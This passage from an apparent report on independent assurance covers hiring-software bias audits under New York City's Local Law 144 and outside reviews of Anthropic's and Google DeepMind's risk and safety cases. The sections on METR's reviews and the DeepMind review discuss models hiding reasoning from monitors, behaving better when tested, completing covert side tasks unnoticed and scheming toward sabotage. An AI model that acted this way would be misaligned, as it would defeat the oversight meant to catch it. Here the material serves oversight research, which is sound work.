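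### What differs from the financial cases

The FAA and the MOD received the engineers' work before anyone was hurt and could have refused to approve it, an advantage the US Treasury lacked in the tax-shelter cases. But the MOD's team did not read its reports properly, and Boeing withheld facts from the FAA. Sending an AI safety case to a regulator will achieve little unless the regulator has people who can question it and a right to see the developer's underlying test results.

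Engineering errors also tend to become harder to dispute. Bankers can defend a wide range of prices as fair even after a deal has gone badly, but investigators could trace the three crashes to specific physical causes. How soon a flaw is exposed depends on what it takes to trigger it. The MAX entered service in 2017 and first crashed the next year, because a single faulty sensor could trigger its flaw. The Nimrod flew for decades with a hot duct near its fuel system before the two combined to destroy an aircraft.

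A manufacturer should have a stronger reason to be honest than most assessors do, because it could lose far more than a fee if its aircraft crashes. Boeing's losses were much larger than anything it could have saved by neglecting the warnings about MCAS. But the threat of a crash deters only people who think one is likely, and a team that believes its aircraft is "safe anyway" has little reason to fear one.

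## Audits of hiring software

Job applicants seldom find out when software wrongly rejects them, so its mistakes are harder to notice than a bad safety case, which a crash can expose. Companies have commissioned outside audits of hiring software since about 2020, longer than they have commissioned any other kind of AI audit. Most of these audits test whether the software treats some groups of applicants worse than others.

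### Two early audits

HireVue sells software that scores candidates on recorded video interviews and short games. In 2020 it hired O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a consultancy led by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, to look for unfairness. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) discloses the audit's limits. The audit covered only HireVue's ready-made assessments for people starting their careers, not the custom assessments HireVue builds for particular clients. ORCAA called it "not a comprehensive audit" and warned that the case might not represent HireVue's business. HireVue chose the case, although ORCAA had encouraged it to pick a hard one. ORCAA interviewed HireVue's staff, a client and advocates for candidates, and reviewed HireVue's documents. It relied on HireVue's account of which fixes the company had made.

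In *Industry leadership*, HireVue's announcement of the audit, its chief data scientist called the audited assessment "representative" (Zuloaga, 2021). The announcement also altered a quotation from ORCAA, which had written "The assessments work as advertised", referring to those it had examined. HireVue quoted this as "The HireVue assessments work as advertised", which sounds like a verdict on its whole range. The announcement did say that the audit concerned a ready-made assessment for early-career hiring, so a careful reader could have worked out the scope.

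HireVue could get this result even without a lenient auditor because it controlled the publicity. The Markup's *Can auditing eliminate bias from algorithms* (2021) reports that Liz O'Sullivan, whose own company sold bias monitoring, complained that HireVue had turned a thoughtful analysis into marketing. O'Neil said she could not comment on the audit.

The audit did prompt at least one change. About 5% of videos contained too little content for the software to score, so HireVue had been sending them to human scorers. It discovered that this happened more often to some ethnic groups than to others. Minority candidates more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know". HireVue began scoring these answers with software, which closed the gap in how often each group was sent to human scorers but doesn't show that candidates got fairer scores.

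The other early audit covered pymetrics, a company that screened candidates using simple games. The company paid researchers at Northeastern University for the audit, and Wilson and colleagues (2021) published the results in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*. According to *Who audits the auditors*, the researchers examined the software's code and found it largely free of social bias, but did not check whether it picked the best applicants.

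| | HireVue | pymetrics |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | A consultancy | University researchers |
| Scope | One kind of ready-made assessment | Discrimination by the screening software |
| Main method | Interviews and documents | Examination of the code |
| Payment | HireVue hired the auditor; the report gives no fee | pymetrics paid, and the researchers disclosed this |
| Control over the text | The report doesn't state HireVue's rights | The company's chief executive was a co-author |
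| What readers received | An eight-page summary, promoted in broader terms | A research paper |

The pymetrics audit was more thorough and disclosed more about the arrangement. But one of its authors was Frida Polli, the company's chief executive according to HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022). Co-authors normally approve a paper before publication, so pymetrics may have had more say over the text than most clients would. An accountant who co-wrote an audit opinion with the client's chief executive would not look independent.

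*Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) nevertheless presents the pymetrics audit as an example of accountability done well. The researchers cooperated with the company and gave it a chance to update its software before facing any sanction. This is a sensible way to get problems fixed, but readers who see only the repaired version can't judge how well the company finds problems without help.

Both companies commissioned their audits voluntarily and chose their auditors. According to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*, ORCAA's chief strategist said that an algorithm audit was whatever the chosen auditor happened to offer. Rumman Chowdhury, another auditor, told The Markup that she had turned down audits when companies demanded to review them before release. Those companies could presumably have looked for a less strict auditor.

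### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the audit online. Employers must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The detailed rules took effect in July 2023.

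The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the tool advances. The auditor then divides that rate by the rate of the most selected group to get an impact ratio. In the city's example, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%), so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. The auditor repeats the calculation by sex and for each combination of sex and race. If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares how often each group scores above the overall median.

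American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination, a guideline known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although an applicant might sue under other laws.

The city's definition of an independent auditor excludes anyone who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, works for the employer or vendor during the audit, or has a financial interest in either of them. This prevents some obvious conflicts, such as a vendor auditing its own product. But the employer or vendor still chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire the same one every year. The ban on employment ends with the audit, so an auditor could take a job with the client the next day.

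The legal duty to have hiring tools audited falls on employers, but vendors such as HireVue decided to arrange audits themselves, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workplace AI Vendors, Employers Rush to Set Bias Auditing Bar*. Several employers may share one audit if they contribute any data they have. Sharing saves money, but the vendor may then choose the auditor of its own tool.

Employers also decide whether the law applies to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the software's score and a recruiter's rating equal weight therefore seems to escape the law. *Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024) points out that two employers using identical software could disagree about whether the law applies, and that job applicants have no formal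 way to challenge either decision. Civil society groups had asked the city to drop this test for that reason, but the city kept it, as industry groups wanted.

### Few published audits and weak enforcement

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted audit reports and 13 had posted the required notices. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer search that found 116 audits in 44 reports published by early November 2024. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had posted one, although nearly all of them use software to manage job applications.

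These counts don't show that most employers were breaking the law, since some may not have used software the law covers. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law or was exempt. An employer could also receive a bad audit result, decide that its tool was exempt, and publish nothing. Nobody knows how often this happens, but published audits may look better than unpublished ones as a result.

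In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law and called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential breaches. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to a newsletter from the Comptroller's office reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

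The fines could be substantial if the city imposed them. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, and the maximum fine is $500 for the first and $1,500 for each later one. An employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year could owe about $546,000. The low chance of getting caught is therefore probably a bigger weakness in the law than the size of the fines.

Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Their firm, DCI Consulting Group, performs these audits and would benefit from tougher enforcement. A new commissioner, Samuel Levine, has since gained more staff and money and made algorithmic decision-making an early priority, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves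 towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that in autumn 2026 he was still stressing enforcement of existing laws as a way to regulate AI. We know of no penalty imposed under Local Law 144 and no confirmed change to its rules in 2026.

### What the required numbers leave out

An auditor can follow the city's rules and still miss serious bias. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates, and these are 15 men and 5 women, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.33. Gerchick and colleagues criticise the use of the median because employers set their own cut-offs.

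When a group is small, a single selection can change its impact ratio substantially. In the city's example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for an impact ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised it to 0.90. The rules also let an auditor exclude any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, as this group does. Excluding small groups avoids publishing unreliable ratios, but it leaves readers with no information about those groups.

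Many applicants also decline to state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied were missing some of this data. The missing data can change an audit's result. Suppose a tool selects 50% of white applicants and 45 of the 100 applicants known to be Black, so the ratio of the Black selection rate to the white rate is 0.90. Another 50 applicants gave no race. If all 50 were Black, the true ratio would be 0.60 if the tool rejected them all and 1.27 if it selected them all.

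Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits for the published audits and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group, and when they assumed the same mix of backgrounds as among the other applicants, the figure fell to 28%. Neither calculation shows that the tools discriminated, but many of the published ratios are too uncertain to be reassuring.

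Some audits had an even weaker connection to real hiring. An auditor without enough records from actual use may substitute "test data", and one report used scores produced by a random number generator. Audits based on real records often pooled several employers' data without showing how much came from each. Four companies, including JetBlue and Pfizer, posted audits of HireVue tools that appeared to share some results. This may be legal, but a JetBlue applicant can't tell from shared results how JetBlue used the tool.

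*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) explains that the rules also largely leave auditors to decide how to get access to the software and what evidence to collect. Auditors have complained about the law's limits. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list the law's metrics and the reliability of its data among the problems they encountered. They work for Eticas, which developed software to help employers comply.

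### What auditors say about their clients

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts in 2023. Many of the auditors already had a relationship with the companies they were auditing. Several also sold advice on responsible AI, and two said this work paid better than auditing alone. Some employers had used another department of their own company as the "independent" auditor.

The auditors disagreed about whether these ties were harmful. Two thought the financial incentive could threaten independence, and two contrasted their field with financial auditing, where Sarbanes-Oxley bans auditors from providing certain other services to the companies they audit. Others argued that working closely with a client led to better data and therefore a better audit. That could well be true, but a firm that helps prepare the data is partly checking its own work.

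The pressure they described was mostly over data. Some clients were "frugal" with records and provided full access only after early results indicated a problem. Others responded to a bad result by insisting that they must have supplied the wrong data. More data is normally welcome, but when clients supply it only after a bad result, only failing tools get a second chance. This resembles opinion shopping with a single auditor, and it can bias the result even if the auditor is honest.

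One auditor said that anyone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", but added that they would never do so themselves. Another described a client that had no data on applicants' sex and assumed an even split. These accounts show that manipulation is possible and that some audits rested on poor data, but not how often auditors gave in to clients. Auditors who had done so would have had little reason to volunteer for an interview.

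The published results suggest that auditors don't hide every problem. Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Each audit covers many groups, so chance would produce some low ratios even for a fair tool, but the auditors still published them. The fixed formula probably reduced bias, as the more objective instrument did among forensic psychologists. Auditors had more freedom in how they described the results. One auditor gave tools a "pass" even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

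No study appears to have measured how much auditors' conflicts of interest changed the results of hiring software audits. The city could find out fairly cheaply with back-checks like those in Gujarat, giving a sample of the original applicant records to a second auditor whom the employer did not choose. The second auditor would need the complete records, because recalculating from records the client selected would reproduce any bias in the selection.

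## Risk reports by AI developers and what outside reviewers found

Employers and vendors keep the records behind audits of hiring software, so outsiders can seldom check the results. But some AI developers have let outside reviewers read unpublished evidence behind their risk reports and publish their conclusions. Readers can therefore compare a developer's conclusions about its own model with those of a reviewer who saw much the same evidence. METR wrote most of these reviews, and most concern Anthropic.

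### The pilot report of 2025

Anthropic's pilot report covered only sabotage risk from two models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Sabotage risk is the risk that a misaligned model (one with aims its developer did not intend) acts on its own in a way that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, the model might hide a flaw in important software or corrupt the data used to train a future model. Anthropic examined nine ways sabotage could lead to catastrophe and concluded that the overall risk was very low but not negligible.

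METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepted that conclusion. The reviewers read the unredacted report, spoke to key employees and saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review. They asked whether any employee had blown the whistle on the report, and gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. METR published the checklist but could not publish the answers.

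METR objected mostly to Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning or evidence of its actions during complex tasks. METR replied that a model might act on a simple bad aim almost automatically, without writing down any reasoning that a monitor could catch. Anthropic had also cited how easily people could trick Opus 4 as a sign that it could not carry out complex plans. METR considered this very weak evidence, since a model that is easily tricked can still be capable.

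Anthropic and METR also differed over how much effort to put into getting the model to perform well. Anthropic found that Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that took more than tens of minutes. METR thought that a very expensive set-up, such as taking a vote among 1,000 attempts, might make the model reliable at many hour-long software tasks. But METR judged that even then the model would be far too weak to pose a sabotage risk.

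An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published review listed 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones. Anthropic had dealt with some issues by revising its report and with others by answering questions. Like a good auditor, METR got the company to make corrections before publication. The published report therefore looks better than Anthropic's first version, but METR disclosed the earlier count, so readers can tell that the first version needed corrections.

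### Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026 Anthropic reported on a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, and again called the sabotage risk very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again agreed with that conclusion but found more problems with the argument than METR's earlier review had. Both reviews rated each main claim separately, so readers can count how often METR doubted a claim itself and how often it doubted only the support for it.

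| METR's ratings | Opus 4 and 4.1 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims rated | 16 | 15 |
| Agreed | 14 | 9 |
| Mostly agreed | 2 | 5 |
| Uncertain | 0 | 1 |
| Disagreed | 0 | 0 |
| Significant fault in the reasoning | 3 | 8 |
| Significant gap in the information supplied | 3 | 0 |

The columns are not fully comparable, because the first describes a report that Anthropic had already revised in response to METR, and the second describes the 11 February version, which Anthropic revised later. Even so, METR found significant faults in the reasoning behind more than half of the claims about Opus 4.6 but did not reject any of the claims.

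One of METR's two major objections was to the evidence that Opus 4.6 had no dangerous aims. Much of this evidence came from artificial tests, and a model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than usual. METR had also seen some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, which suggested that the assessment might have missed more. METR was uncertain about only one claim, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad aims from such an assessment.

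The other major objection concerned how much the model could do by itself. Anthropic's main evidence that this was limited was a small survey of its employees, which METR did not expect to catch worrying new abilities reliably. Anthropic had made few testable predictions about long tasks. It also had not tried hard enough to bring out the model's ability to conceal its reasoning. For instance, it could have trained the model to do so.

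Private correspondence changed METR's view on several smaller points. For example, Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at carrying out a suspicious side task unnoticed during normal work. It then told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the true score was probably lower. METR became slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried about undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments. The methodological problems had probably made the model look more dangerous than it was, so a wish to reassure readers can't explain them.

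METR added that it was more confident in its conclusion because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That evidence did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model. It is also fairly weak evidence about sabotage, because a flaw that a model planted for later might not show up within weeks. The record is also much shorter than the 30 years of flights available to the engineers who thought the Nimrod was "safe anyway".

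### A survey of 16 employees

METR's harshest review concerned another part of Anthropic's work from February 2026. Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that this argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff and that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

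The sample was too small to rule out much. Suppose one in ten of Anthropic's researchers had seen the model do something that should cause concern. A random sample of 16 would miss all of them about 19% of the time, compared with less than 0.2% for a sample of 60.

METR criticised the framing of the survey's questions, which a bigger sample would not have fixed, and wanted more finely graded answers. If a question allows only "yes" or "no", for example, a researcher who thinks the model could do half of a colleague's job may have to give the same "no" as someone who thinks the model is useless. METR's earlier research had also shown that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to similar surveys.

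Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative. The survey covered 16 people, so one answer was 6% of the total and the error could hardly have changed the result by itself. But it made the model look safer, and someone checking the responses against the summary could have caught it. METR no longer listed the error in its updated review, which took account of changes Anthropic planned to make.

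Anthropic's argument had a larger gap, because it focused on whether AI could fully automate research. METR pointed out that AI might greatly speed up AI research long before it could replace the researchers, and that this could also be dangerous. Within months, this speedup was the main question between them.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. So Anthropic was probably right, but a reader in February had no good reason to be as confident as Anthropic was. A developer that reaches correct conclusions from poor evidence will look reliable until it builds a model for which its conclusion is wrong.

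### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's next risk report, in August 2026, covered the models it had on 15 July. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

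METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold speed-up, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was defensible, since Anthropic's best estimate was under two and Anthropic suspected even that was high. But the wording left out Anthropic's uncertainty, so readers could reasonably have taken "not yet" to mean that it had ruled out a twofold speed-up, when it thought one was plausible.

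This omission looks more like the effect of a conflict of interest than anything in the February report, because the company had written down the doubt and then left it out of the public version. It doesn't prove that the company meant to mislead, since people often drop qualifications when they shorten a technical document, and an editor with nothing to gain might have made the same cut.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These judgments can both be right because a company sets an early warning threshold below the point of serious danger to give itself time to prepare. It gains that time only if it recognises that it has crossed the threshold.

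METR published this review on 5 November, nearly four months after the date the report covered. If Anthropic was by then improving its models at twice the old rate, they improved as much during that delay as they would have in over seven months at the old rate. An outside review of something that changes this fast can be accurate but too late to serve as a warning.

METR staff reviewed another section of the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the review as relatively lightweight, because the reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions after hearing its comments.

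The commentator Mowshowitz, who had access only to the public text, complained in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic at several points conceded versions of his objections but left its conclusions unchanged. He also found it odd that the core list of dangers left out cyberattacks. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the company's directors, had the power to request an external review of the report but had not used it. A review requested by the Trust would have slightly reduced managers' control over who checks their work.

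### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

For its November 2026 assessment, METR went beyond reviewing a report and collected its own evidence on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

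METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. That estimate is very uncertain, and Brinsa reports that the team was not unanimous. Much of the public evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks.

| Estimate | Speed-up |
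|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2; neither 1.3 nor 3 would have surprised it |
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same analysis with other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Analysis including models from all developers | 1.4 |

Anthropic would make about 16 months' worth of progress in a year at 1.3 times the old rate, and three years' worth at three times the old rate. The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so it understates how wrong the figure could be. Brinsa reports that METR thought most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

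METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, and it was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The polls also measured a different kind of speed-up, because a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still spend days waiting for a training run. They are another reason to be wary of the February survey, since staff who are so impressed by a tool may also misjudge its limits.

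Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had expected, though Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it would probably have repeated any error in the records it received. Midway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, which shows that a developer can narrow the scope after the work has begun. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on this, so the decision doesn't show that Anthropic was hiding a bad result.

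### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic redacted from this assessment most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Redactions had mattered much less in earlier reviews. METR judged those in the 2025 pilot report justified on balance. Only the redactions about differences between models affected METR's assessment, and Anthropic followed METR's suggestion to tell readers what kind of information it had withheld.

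METR examined five redacted passages in the Opus 4.6 risk report and thought that publishing them would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without much improving the public's understanding. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions apart from what the text notes.

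The subject probably explains much of the change. A company can publish most of its evidence that a model does not sabotage software without telling rivals how to build a better one. But evidence on how fast its research is going, and why, comes close to describing its methods. Redactions are therefore likely to be heaviest on the question that METR and Anthropic now disagree about.

Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions, according to METR, was that the confidential details could help its competitors speed up. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but he called the material commercially sensitive and made the same argument about competitors.

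This is a better reason than ordinary trade secrecy, because helping every developer to speed up could increase the danger that the assessment was meant to measure. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason, and outsiders can't tell which redactions it justifies. In its earlier reviews, METR examined Anthropic's redactions and published its opinion of them. This time it recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that the public had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

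In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) would have preferred fewer redactions but thought the assessment worth having even with them. He suggested that Congress demand the full version, by subpoena if necessary. Showing the evidence to a government body bound by confidentiality would address Anthropic's concern about its rivals, provided that the body had staff able to judge it.

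### The argument for publishing the evidence

About six weeks before METR's assessment came out, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. Cotra considers it too early to talk of "verifying" safety claims, because most company claims are too vague to prove or disprove and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra argues that investigators should work more like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risk and looking for ways to test them.

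Cotra expects three benefits from publication. Companies could learn about each other's safety practices in enough detail to copy them, which they struggle to do in private for social and legal reasons. Scientists outside the industry could join the debate, and they would also be harmed by a catastrophe but have less to gain than employees do from rapid development. Finally, readers could judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, readers can't tell whether the investigation was any good, and a company can more easily get away with choosing a friendly evaluator.

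The third benefit is the most relevant to commissioned assurance, because publication makes something like a back-check possible. A second expert could check whether the evidence supports the evaluator's conclusion. Outsiders would still have to trust the evaluator not to lie about what it saw, but they would no longer have to trust its judgment on hard scientific questions.

The first benefit is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's objection, because details that help rivals copy a safety practice may also help them build stronger models. That risk is smaller for a method of monitoring AI agents than for a forecast of training progress. Cotra accepts that perfect transparency is impossible and that even METR's investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, did not include its prompts or code. The November assessment was much less transparent, and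 METR did not have the right to disclose more.

### A review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Reviewers can also find serious problems with almost no access. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind claimed that, to succeed, a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and have situational awareness, roughly an understanding of what it is and the setting it operates in. DeepMind then used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

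*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes how six reviewers examined this argument for about a day a week over three months. They used a method called Assurance 2.0, in which a safety case succeeds only if no credible doubt remains that could change its conclusion. They first read the case separately and noted their concerns. They then checked each step of the argument, made their own list of ways the model could cause harm, and built counter-arguments to the main claim. One of the reviewers, Robin Bloomfield, helped develop Assurance 2.0, so this was not a neutral test of the method. The reviewers acknowledged that one part of it, a formal weighing of the evidence, produced nothing directly useful.

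Some of the reviewers' concerns were about scope. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm". It said the case covered "internal deployment" but did not make clear whether this meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. The reviewers also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on releasing the model or had written it only as research.

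The reviewers also disputed DeepMind's premise that people under normal oversight can't cause severe harm. DeepMind had inferred from it that a scheming model would need exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. Both accidents required only access to an important system and a failure of ordinary controls, not stealth.

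The second example, Knight Capital, is the weaker one. The reviewers had defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties, and Knight Capital lost less than $500 million. CrowdStrike's update caused an estimated $2 billion or more of losses in Britain alone, so it does contradict the premise. It shows that DeepMind's argument had not ruled out Gemini 2.5 Pro doing something similar, but not that the model could or would do so.

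Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers obtain the following from a developer:

- the purpose of the safety case and the decision it supports
- a definition of the harm it covers and a reason for drawing the line there
- a description of the whole system, including any tools, memory and safeguards
- a description of where the system will be used and who will oversee it
- how long the case remains valid and what would invalidate it
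- the analysis the developer used to identify hazards and estimate risks

The request about validity matters especially for AI because developers are trying to give their models some of the abilities that a case like this relies on them not having, whereas an aircraft manufacturer doesn't normally try to make a safety assumption false after certification.

DeepMind played only a small part in the review. It clarified the main claim beforehand and had a chance to comment on a draft, so the reviewers had little reason to please it. But they could not question DeepMind the way METR questioned Anthropic about Opus 4.6. METR asked about two dozen questions, and some of the answers resolved its objections. DeepMind may also have good answers to some of the reviewers' objections.

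### How often outsiders disagreed

METR agreed in all four of its reviews of the sabotage and automated-research reports that the risk of catastrophe was low. In three of them it found significant faults in the support for that conclusion, and in one of those three it called the evidence inadequate. It questioned a headline judgment only in the fourth review, in August, and that judgment concerned the early warning threshold. Barrett and colleagues also criticised DeepMind's argument but did not show that its model was dangerous. So far, informed outsiders have disagreed with developers much more often about the strength of the evidence than about the conclusions.

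METR's agreement that the risk was low is limited evidence of its independence, because if these models really were too weak to cause a catastrophe, a lenient reviewer and a strict one would both have agreed. Its published criticisms are better evidence. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, which a reviewer that mainly wanted to please Anthropic would not have written. But METR has not yet had to tell a developer that a model is too dangerous to release when the developer wants to release it, which is when pressure from a client would be greatest.

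There are also very few outside reviews. In April 2026, the closest comparable work Barrett and colleagues knew of was METR's reviews of Anthropic. Developers can refuse outside review or decline to publish a safety case, so the companies that have had a detailed review are probably among the more careful or more confident. Reports that nobody has reviewed may not be as good.

The errors reviewers found don't favour Anthropic consistently enough to show a motive. Anthropic counted a missing answer as a negative, overlooked the danger of partial automation and stated "not yet by a factor of 2" too confidently, all of which made its models look safer. The fourth error, faulty tests of covert behaviour, made Opus 4.6 look more dangerous. If honest mistakes were equally likely to favour the company or count against it, at least three out of four would favour it 31% of the time. Reviewers also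 look harder for overconfidence than for excessive caution, so they will tend to find more of it.

People who don't sell AI models also underestimated how much AI would speed up research. METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, according to Mowshowitz, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected one of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The same forecast from Anthropic would have looked like a clear case of a conflict of interest making a company too optimistic.

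## Contracts between AI developers and outside evaluators

METR says it takes no funding from the leading AI developers (Curi 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). That removes the most obvious conflict of interest from its reviews. But the developer still decides whether to give METR access, what to show it, and sometimes whether it may publish.

Evaluators have begun to disclose these terms. METR did so for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 (METR, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the team METR now has inside Anthropic. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit research lab Transluce sets out what it agreed to in November 2026. The table compares these arrangements with those for METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered four companies.

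| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Four companies | Inside Anthropic | Inside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | METR | METR | METR | METR | Transluce |
| Selection | By agreement with OpenAI | By agreement with Anthropic | Companies chose to take part | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose Transluce and approves its staff |
| Payment | None | None | None | None | None |
| Free computing | Use of the model | Use of the model | Use of internal models | Internal tools and equipment | Computing, devices and workspace |
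| Access | Final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning | Model, questionnaire and researcher interview | Best internal models, raw reasoning and non-public information | Like an employee's, for six people | Some models, alignment tests, transcripts and safety-case documents |
| Editing or approval | OpenAI had to approve the post | Anthropic could edit; METR signed off | No right to approve the public report | No veto over conclusions | Transluce has editorial control |
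| Redaction | OpenAI could block conclusions based on non-public information | Through its edits | Companies could remove their own non-public information | Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| Ending it | One-off evaluation | One-off evaluation | Any company could leave silently | Anthropic can withdraw access | Six-week pilot |

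### Approving, editing and leaving

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding that this review would check only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions afterward. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

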